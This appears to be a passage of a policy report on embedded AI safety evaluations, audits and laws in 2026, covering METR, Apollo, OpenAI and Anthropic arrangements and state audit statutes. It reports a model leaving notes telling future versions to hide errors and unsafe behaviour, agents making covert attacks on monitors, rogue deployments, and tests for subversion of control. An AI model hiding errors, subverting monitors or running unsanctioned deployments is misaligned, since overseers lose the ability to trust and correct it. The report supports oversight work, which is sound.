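According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. If later training had stopped the model from writing such notes without removing the underlying tendency, a test of the finished model could easily have missed the problem.

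AISI has suggested testing at several points in a model's life, including when a model in training overtakes the best existing one and when a developer connects a released model to new tools. The final version still needs testing because it is the one customers get. Apollo is not a neutral party, since it would gain work from embedded assessments, but its point about timing is still valid.

Embedded evaluators can also read records of a model's real work, where fewer cues suggest a test. This reduces the problem of evaluation awareness but does not remove it.

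### METR's pilot at Anthropic

In March 2026 METR carried out what Charnock and colleagues call the first embedded assessment of an AI developer's internal systems. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the monitoring and security around Anthropic's internal agents. METR (2026) reports that he found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched. METR judged that none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. The exercise also produced records of agents making covert attacks, which Anthropic can use to improve its monitors.

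Readers cannot check METR's judgement about severity, because the 26-page report went to Anthropic and even within METR only some staff saw a redacted version. The pilot is good evidence that a skilled person can find real flaws this way, but weak evidence about how many flaws remain, because one person looked at part of the system for three weeks.

In October, CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the non-profits METR and Redwood Research had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a three-week pilot. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

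### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, covers more companies in less depth. It concerns the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR first wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, METR wrote the public report. METR designed the exercise to assess whole companies at regular intervals, independently of any product release.

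The report is about rogue deployments, which METR defines as sets of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR sorted its evidence into means (the harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards). It drew on its own tests, information from the companies, published documents and the pilot at Anthropic.

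METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against efforts to find and stop them. It expected the robustness they could achieve to increase substantially within months. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* omits "plausibly" from its summary, which makes the conclusion sound more certain than it is. METR did not report that any such deployment was under way.

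The terms gave METR more editorial freedom than its earlier agreements, which had required it to submit some reports for approval. But any company could withdraw without public notice at any point before it approved the disclosure of its information, even after seeing an alarming private report. The four companies named may therefore not be all those that started.

The companies could also redact any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting details are missing without a note. METR also admits that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced the work. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. A lack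 of criticism of one company is therefore not praise, though none of this makes METR's conclusion wrong.

### Anthropic's three tiers

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Much of the negotiation that followed was about what the evaluators could publish. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic then became more open.

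Anthropic announced three tiers of access on 15 October. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. Those in the top tier also get access similar to an employee's.

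Only METR is in the top tier. Six of its staff have company computers, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. The six work separately from the rest of METR, and even colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see their material.

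Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Anthropic invited METR, whereas a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

Anthropic also wants evaluators to be expert and independent. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026), the company's conditions for assessing the most advanced models include economic and operational independence. Anthropic's arrangement with the consultancy Accenture fits this condition poorly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluations and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with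 the companies they assess.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The agreements cover different subjects, and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that the scope of one of METR's two assessments was still under discussion. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account of any of the four agreements.

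| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The company's risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about whether models subvert control, for agreed models and periods | METR: misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and monitoring. Transluce: alignment tests after training. Goodfire: the inner workings of models during training |
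| Duration | Anthropic's chief executive has committed to an ongoing arrangement | Four months | METR begins with one training run. Transluce plans further work in 2027 |
| Staff contact | Employees may share information as with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Employees whom OpenAI has approved. Apollo can propose others | Discussions with relevant staff, depending on the assessment |
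| Publication | No approval needed | Two public reports with conclusions, methods and limits | OpenAI expects public reports. Goodfire's findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can publicly dispute a redaction | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain the effect | OpenAI's summary of the agreements does not set out separate rights for each |

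METR will be free to set its own priorities within the training run, so it can look for failures that OpenAI had not thought of. In 2027, Transluce plans to examine how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessments may achieve little if their findings do not affect decisions. Only someone who can follow those decisions can check whether the findings affect them.

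Goodfire's role is closer to helping OpenAI than to checking it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares that role to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Goodfire's research may make models safer, but it should not count as an independent check.

All these assessments concern severe risk, not everyday mistakes.

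### Apollo's four claims and how to test them

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make confidently if it is to continue safely. OpenAI has adopted slightly different versions of these claims as the scope of the pilot. Apollo will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment and control mechanisms or those of its successors.

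Apollo will get relevant code and datasets, along with training records that include the model's reasoning and rewards, and will be able to query versions of the model saved during training. For the first stage, OpenAI also promises details of its monitoring systems and the behaviour those systems have flagged. An evaluator could use this material to test the claims as follows.

| Claim | Possible test |
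|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Find cases in the training records where the model hid an error or weakened a safeguard, and check whether they earned higher rewards than comparable honest work. Query saved versions to find when the behaviour began |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | Give the model chances to interfere with monitoring or with a successor's training, in new situations that OpenAI has not trained it on |
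| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Search records of real work, follow up the monitors' alerts, and read a random sample that no monitor flagged |
| Monitors would detect the reasoning behind subversion | Mix known examples into ordinary records and count how many the monitors catch. Check whether the model can carry out such a plan without writing it down |

Apollo originally wanted tests to suggest that the model has no propensity for subversion. In the version OpenAI adopted, the claim is that strong tests do not elicit subversion. Repeated failures to provoke a model support OpenAI's version directly, but they support Apollo's only if the tests were realistic enough.

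The claim about internal use is the hardest to establish because it covers every session. Suppose agents ran ten million sessions in the agreed period, and Apollo read a random 10,000 and found no subversion. At 95 per cent confidence, the rate of subversion could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, or 3,000 of the ten million sessions. If readers recognised only half of the attempts they saw, the limit would rise to about 6,000 sessions. The claim about internal use therefore depends on the claim that the reasoning is detectable. A targeted search of the monitors' alerts may be a better way to find an attempt, but it cannot show that there were none.

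Apollo will publish its findings on training separately from those on tests, internal use and detectability. OpenAI has to agree in advance to the models and months each report covers, so readers should note which ones are included.

### Employee-like access

Critics argue that OpenAI's terms fall short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She said the evaluators had very narrow access: only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

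OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

OpenAI's reply does not dispute the restrictions. Unlike an ordinary employee, Apollo's team cannot ask OpenAI staff a question without telling management. This matters most for problems the evaluators do not already suspect, such as a monitor that was off last week, which an engineer might mention in passing. Mowshowitz, who considers the pilot valuable and its partners credible, also concludes that it does not meet Altman's earlier commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement among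 AI companies, without mentioning that commitment.

Apollo also cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer described the week without a monitor and no surviving log showed it, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation to publish that information. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions, but could not repeat what the engineer had said.

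METR's access at Anthropic appears much closer to an employee's, although it excludes model architecture. Anthropic's announcement only describes the terms, and METR's reports will be better evidence of how the arrangement works in practice. METR has said it will openly describe its scope, its access and the limits on its work.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Access to staff is useful only if they feel free to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports the initial accusation that they had passed confidential information to an outside safety organisation. Early reports did not identify the organisation or the information.

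Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as writing that the company told him verbally it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied leaking intellectual property. All three dismissed researchers believe that the company punished them for their work on safety.

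OpenAI rejects this. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and their firing had nothing to do with raising concerns. It also said its investigation had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, but gave no details.

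Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal account, reports that OpenAI suspected a leak about the internal design of its models. Its security staff examined the researchers' phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with an outside safety researcher. They could have done so to hide a leak or out of ordinary caution. Outsiders can confirm the dismissals, but they cannot determine the reason without the messages or OpenAI's findings.

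The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the case as a pretext to pull back from METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the following month. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who saw colleagues lose their jobs after contact with outsiders may be more reluctant to answer an evaluator's questions. An approved list could reassure them by making clear which conversations are allowed, but it could also give OpenAI more control over who has them.

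### What redaction removed from METR's November report

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is an example of readers getting a conclusion without the evidence behind it. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed employees. Anthropic treats this project as separate from the embedded evaluators it announced in October.

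METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that figure very uncertain. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have been improving its models at 1.2 times the earlier speed without AI's contribution, because AI accounted for 0.8 of the increase from 1 to 2.

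Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's benchmark estimate, which included newer unreleased models, was a speed-up of 1.9 times, compared with 1.7 times in Anthropic's card for Haiku 5.5. METR's margin of error ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the difference could be due to chance. Internal access also helped METR judge informal staff polls, in which employees had estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR gave those answers little weight because staff had put little effort into them and because individual gains do not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

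METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful for its conclusions. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the redacted material included an analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress. Readers can still see METR's statement that it saw no significant bottlenecks for the next 12 months, and its warning that its understanding had changed several times and that it was not confident in this conclusion. But they cannot examine the data to judge for themselves how confident to be.

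METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret some of the evidence, so other experts might well have read it differently. Trusting METR's honesty does not solve this problem, because an honest evaluator can still misread ambiguous data.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, increasing the danger METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, and it applies to much of the evidence about research acceleration, because the facts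 that best explain the speed-up are often the ones a competitor would most like to have.

The assessment was still far more informative than Anthropic's own account. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared the public and private versions of the August risk report with other internal data and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR's right to disclose that redactions mattered was also valuable. Without it, the November report would have looked better supported than it was.

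Anthropic's October terms allow only narrow redactions in categories fixed in advance. They might have left readers with more of the evidence, depending on how broadly Anthropic defines the categories. If "model architecture" included any technique that makes training more efficient, a report under the new terms could lose much the same material.

### GovAI's recommendations and the objections

Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously and to cover at least how the developer monitors and restricts its internal agents and whether its models are aligned. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar work and could see anything else they asked for unless the developer gave a specific reason to refuse. They would publish detailed reports at least every quarter and state whether any redactions were material. A named senior employee would be responsible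 for the developer's response, and serious unresolved problems would go to the developer's board or another oversight body. The developer would then publish its plan for dealing with the recommendations.

Developers worry mainly about leaks. An evaluator on site may overhear a conversation about an unrelated project, or learn engineers' problem-solving methods by watching them work. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-owned devices, supervision, records of what evaluators open, and a waiting period before they can join a competitor. Some senior bank examiners in the United States similarly must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. But on-site work can be safer than remote testing, because the company does not have to send access credentials over the internet.

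But these protections can weaken an assessment. An engineer may be less candid if a company escort is in the room, and METR has asked developers to allow private interviews. A ban on joining competitors protects secrets but makes the job less attractive to people with scarce skills. Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before publication. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let the company suppress the findings the public most needs. The silent exit in the Frontier Risk Report could have had the same effect.

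Developers also worry about their reputation and legal position. Evaluators may find evidence of misconduct, and a court may order them to hand over their notes. Charnock and colleagues cite the American bank Capital One, which a court ordered to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments remain voluntary, only companies that invite scrutiny take on this risk. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will have to bear much of it, since an assessment that could never embarrass anyone would provide little assurance.

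Developers would mostly need to provide staff time for vetting, supervision and answering questions. Much of this resembles the work of taking on new employees, and a standard contract would reduce the rest. The shortage of evaluators is harder to fix. Continuous assessment would take 72 specialists if each of the three areas needed a team of six at each of the four companies in the Frontier Risk Report. This figure is only illustrative, since one team might cover several areas, but METR's first pilot used a single person. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

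A small team has to choose between checking many systems lightly and checking a few thoroughly. The same organisations also test models before release, and Charnock and colleagues expect that these organisations may have to take people off that work. Until more evaluators are available, a developer could start with the monitoring of its most powerful internal agents, let the evaluators choose which records to examine, and have them return after it has fixed the problems they find. OpenAI's patches from the summer pilot would be a sensible place to begin.

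## Audits against a standard and the laws that require them

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company met fixed criteria, such as a law, an industry standard or the company's own published policy. Evaluators like METR's staff at Anthropic are freer to investigate whatever worries them. Fixed criteria make companies easier to compare, but a favourable opinion means little if the criteria are weak.

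### From criteria to a published opinion

Suppose a company sells a travel assistant like the one in the earlier examples. In its published policy, the company promises that its safety team approves every change to the assistant's tools, permissions or filters before the change reaches customers. The company hires an auditor to check whether it kept this promise last year.

The auditor must first define the **criteria** precisely. "Approves" could mean a signature, a chat message or a failure to object, so the auditor settles on a dated record made before release by a named member of the safety team. Kalkar and colleagues want auditors to record such choices in a plan before testing starts and to justify any later changes. Otherwise, an auditor could loosen the definition after seeing the results.

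The **scope** is the public assistant over twelve months. It excludes a version with a higher spending limit that the company's staff use.

The auditor needs **access** to the approval records, the software's log of what changed and when, and the people who did the work. Kim and colleagues have written interview questions for everyone involved with an AI system, from its leaders and developers to its users and the people it affects, along with a grid for scoring the answers against good practice. They tried these on a document-tagging tool at a private firm and a housing-assistance tool at a public agency. The trials and six expert interviews gave early evidence that the method finds real problems, though neither tool resembled an agent that acts on its user's behalf. An engineer interviewed at the travel company might mention that urgent fixes go out before they are approved.

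The assistant changed 200 times during the year, so the auditor takes a **sample**. Suppose ten of the 200 changes went out without prior approval. The chance that a random sample of 25 contains none of them is

C(190, 25) / C(200, 25) ≈ 0.25,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With a sample of 60, the chance falls to about 3%. The auditor, not the company, has to pick the sample, and has to compare the company's list of changes with the software log. If the list omits urgent fixes, no sample drawn from it will ever include one.

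The auditor finds that three of 60 sampled changes reached customers before anyone approved them, and that one of the three removed the confirmation step for payments under $200. The March log is missing. Kalkar and colleagues would let the auditor report insufficient evidence for that month, so that a company cannot improve its result by withholding records.

In its **response**, the company can then correct factual errors, fix the problems or dispute them. Kalkar and colleagues want the auditor to retest any fix, check that the fix has not broken anything else, and leave unresolved disputes visible in the record.

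Finally, the auditor publishes an **opinion** that the company usually followed its policy, but that three of 60 sampled changes went out early and one of those weakened a payment safeguard. In the opinion, the auditor also discloses the missing log and the exclusion of the staff version.

Testing the model would have found none of this, since the assistant might have asked for confirmation every time it should have during the test. But the audit does not measure how often the assistant books the wrong Friday. The company would also have met the criterion if its safety team had approved a dangerous change, as long as the approval was signed and on time.

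Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a whole company by one part of it. They want auditors to examine a company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its decision-making together. An auditor who examines only a well-behaved public product might miss an internal tool with broader permissions. A company might also protect its customers' accounts well but leave its model weights easy to steal, and a thief could then run the model without any of its safeguards.

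### Four levels of assurance

To show how much confidence an audit deserves, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the auditor takes on trust | Resulting confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, its written reasoning, the option to switch off filters, a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | No glaring problems in the system examined, but little about the company as a whole |
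| 2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to model internals, samples of training and test logs, incident records, interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving | Likely to catch negligence and cherry-picked results, but not sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data, and authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Likely to catch most concealment |
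| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Very little, such as the soundness of well-studied cryptography | Strong enough to rule out significant deception, as in arms control |

In January 2026 they called level 1 the peak of current practice. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic sabotage report among the first examples, although some professions would not call such a brief exercise an audit. They expected level 2 to become possible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it, and thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. They recommended level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

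The levels measure the auditor's confidence rather than the company's safety, so an auditor with level 3 access could be very confident that a company's safeguards are poor.

### Where the arrangements of late 2026 fall

METR's October arrangement with Anthropic provides roughly the access that level 2 requires. It is open-ended, and METR accepts no payment, which meets a condition that Brundage and colleagues set only at level 3. But Anthropic withholds its model architecture, while a level 3 auditor could examine everything. Besides having this access, a level 2 auditor has to reproduce some of the company's tests and confirm that the model it examines is the one customers use. METR's reports under the new terms will show whether it has done this.

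METR's November review of Anthropic's research speed used internal data and interviews over eleven weeks, so it came close to level 2 on a single question. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI falls between levels 1 and 2. Apollo has the sort of material a level 2 auditor would want, including training records and saved versions of a model. But it is checking four claims about model behaviour and can talk only to approved staff, so a good result would reveal little about OpenAI as a whole.

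Some other checks fall below level 1. Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release, and METR's August review of Anthropic's misalignment argument relied only on the written report.

Auditors' access has improved faster than the auditing profession has developed. Strictly speaking, nobody can yet carry out a full level 2 audit, because Brundage and colleagues want accredited auditors at that level, and Kalkar and colleagues report that neither the criteria nor the institutions for accrediting AI evaluators exist.

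### Who pays the auditor and who chooses

Companies mostly choose and pay their own evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. This gave agencies a reason to be generous, and investors relied on ratings that did not reflect the risk.

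New laws prevent the crudest version of this problem by banning fees that depend on the result. But an auditor that charges $1 million a year and hopes to keep a client for five years could still lose $4 million in future fees if its first report is harsh.

Kalkar and colleagues would break this link by making companies pay compulsory fees into a fund. A separate administrator would choose and pay the auditor, and neither companies nor auditors would help to run the fund. In the United States, listed companies already pay for the body that oversees their auditors, and drug companies pay fees towards the government's review of their trials. A voluntary fund is weaker. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on its platforms, but the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust.

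A compulsory fund would give its administrator great power, and a badly run fund could send incompetent auditors to every company. Kalkar and colleagues want a public body to approve the fund's budget and an independent auditor to check its accounts every year. These measures would help prevent waste but would not guarantee good choices of auditor. Still, the administrator has less reason to favour a lenient auditor than the company being audited does.

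Auditors can also depend on a client for other paid work. Kalkar and colleagues want to bar auditors from selling advice to the companies they assess, as American law bars financial auditors from selling some services to their clients. All four authors belong to an evaluation foundation that might gain from wider demand for independent evaluation, but their point about incentives does not depend on their neutrality.

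### Accreditation, job moves and oversight

Separate finances do not guarantee independent judgement. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of evaluators who often share friends, professional networks and assumptions about AI risk with the developers' staff. They want accredited bodies to certify evaluators through practical tests, some hidden among ordinary assignments.

Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between auditing and the AI industry. An earlier version of AB 1405, a California bill on auditors, would have barred them from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. According to the official summary of the enacted version in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it, and no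 one may conduct an audit if their interests or relationships would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The summary mentions no fixed waiting period, so an auditor who hopes to join the company a month after the audit may still have a reason to be lenient.

Someone also has to check the auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation and whose standards the government would approve. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that an oversight body re-examine randomly chosen audits, high-stakes audits and audits that attract credible complaints. An auditor whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis at its own expense.

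California will have part of such a system under AB 1405, which will let the public report misconduct by registered auditors and let a state agency investigate, remove auditors from the register and refer cases for enforcement. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) cites the agency's estimate that oversight under an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

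### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the only American state that requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each company must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

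The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which requires each company to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover subjects such as danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and the internal use of models. The company writes the framework itself, so it can make the audit easier to pass by promising less. The best framework in SaferAI's ratings scored 34%, which suggests there is a lot of room for weak promises.

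Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. An auditor who checks compliance with the whole section therefore has grounds to compare a system card's claims about such risk with the test records behind them. Audits that make this comparison could be much more valuable than audits that only check that the right documents exist.

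The company must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result, but the company chooses and pays the auditor. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a joint business venture between them would count.

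The auditor's report must state whether the company substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security or public safety, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit. State officials also receive a redacted version. Section 10 does not give the auditor the right to dispute a redaction in public, a right METR has under its agreement with Anthropic.

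The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) puts the maximum penalty for a first violation at $1 million. That is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company covered, so bad publicity may be a stronger incentive to comply than the fine.

The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have had such standards for decades, but auditing standards for AI safety are still rudimentary, so two auditors could apply quite different tests and both claim to have complied.

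### California, New York, Europe and the White House Accord

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a body that a public authority has recognised as competent to assess AI systems. California's SB 813 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) does not require anyone to hire an IVO, but it gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set the rules for recognising them. An IVO must have technical expertise and be free of the assessed company's control, though it may accept payment from that company at market rates.

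AB 1405 requires auditors to register before they offer or conduct covered AI audits in California, starting 1 January 2029. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that checks the internal controls or systems a company needs to comply with state law. If the same definition applies to AB 1405, a security firm that tests a travel assistant for a customer by attacking it would not have to register.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that the act, like California's earlier frontier-model law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to describe how they use outside assessors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither state requires an independent audit.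 A developer might be able to comply by explaining that it uses outside assessors very little.

In the EU, developers of the most capable models can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to having qualified, independent outsiders test models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks on the scale of society. Signatories are exempt if the model is similar to or safer than one that has already gone through the process, or if they looked early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The commitment covers tests of models, so evaluators need not judge whether the company follows its own policies.

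The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, so a company that hires a lenient auditor risks only criticism. Kalkar and colleagues fear that such self-regulation will weaken independent verification.

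The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress from July 2026, would go further by requiring very large developers to be assessed every six months by independent verification organizations (IVOs) licensed through the Department of Commerce.

### Which of these rules reach product risks

| Text | Who has to act | Outside check | Product risks of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, from 2028 | Annual audit | Almost entirely outside it |
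| California SB 813 | A state agency, by 2028 | None required | An IVO could assess them if someone hired it |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors, from 2029 | None required | Only if another state law requires controls for them |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, from 2027 | Description of any outside assessments | Largely outside it |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Independent model tests, with exceptions | Only when harm reaches a systemic scale |
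| White House Accord | Six signatories, voluntarily | An external auditor | Dependent on what each company agrees with its auditor |

The Illinois General Assembly defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model that escapes control, or an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime by a model. If an assistant bought the wrong $400 ticket for a million customers, the Illinois auditor would have no duty to look for the error, because the total loss would be $400 million, spread over a million incidents.

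The Act also applies only to companies that train very large models. Most agents run on a model that another company trained, so the Act doesn't cover a travel company that gives its assistant too much access to customers' mailboxes, whether or not the model's developer passes its audits.

Kalkar and colleagues describe a Connecticut pilot, enacted in May 2026, in which up to five independent verification organizations will assess AI systems against risk standards set by the state. The pilot could cover everyday harm because the assessments apply to whole systems and are not limited to catastrophes. But it is voluntary, so the companies with the weakest products have the least reason to join.

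Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover unintended behaviour, such as an agent permanently deleting important files, along with misuse, information security and effects like emotional dependence on AI. No law in the table requires an audit that broad.

### Certificates for agents

Companies that buy assistants often look for a certificate instead. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company wrote the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents. It covers privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society, and combines a review of the audited company's controls with tests of the agent. That makes it more relevant to wrong bookings and leaked emails than an Illinois audit is.

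A company that insures agents loses money when they fail, so it has a reason to set strict requirements. But a company that promotes a certificate also wants many customers to get it, and very strict requirements would discourage them. Two of Brundage's co-authors work for the company behind AIUC-1, so their paper is not entirely impartial in supporting auditing and insurance.

More general certificates cover less of an agent's behaviour.

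| Certificate or report | What it covers | What a buyer of the travel assistant still needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | A company's controls for protecting customers' data and systems | Whether a planted email can make the assistant send that data away |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | How a company manages information security | The same |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages its AI systems and their risks | How often the assistant makes mistakes, and whether the company accepts too much risk |
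| AIUC-1 | An agent's controls and its performance in tests | Which version, tools and permissions the tests covered, and how strong the attacks were |

An audit against a management standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 checks whether a company has a process for finding and handling risks. A company could measure a 30% success rate for attacks on its assistant, record it properly, have the right executive accept the risk, and keep its certificate. The certificate would be accurate about the company's process, but it would not prove to a buyer that the assistant resists attacks.

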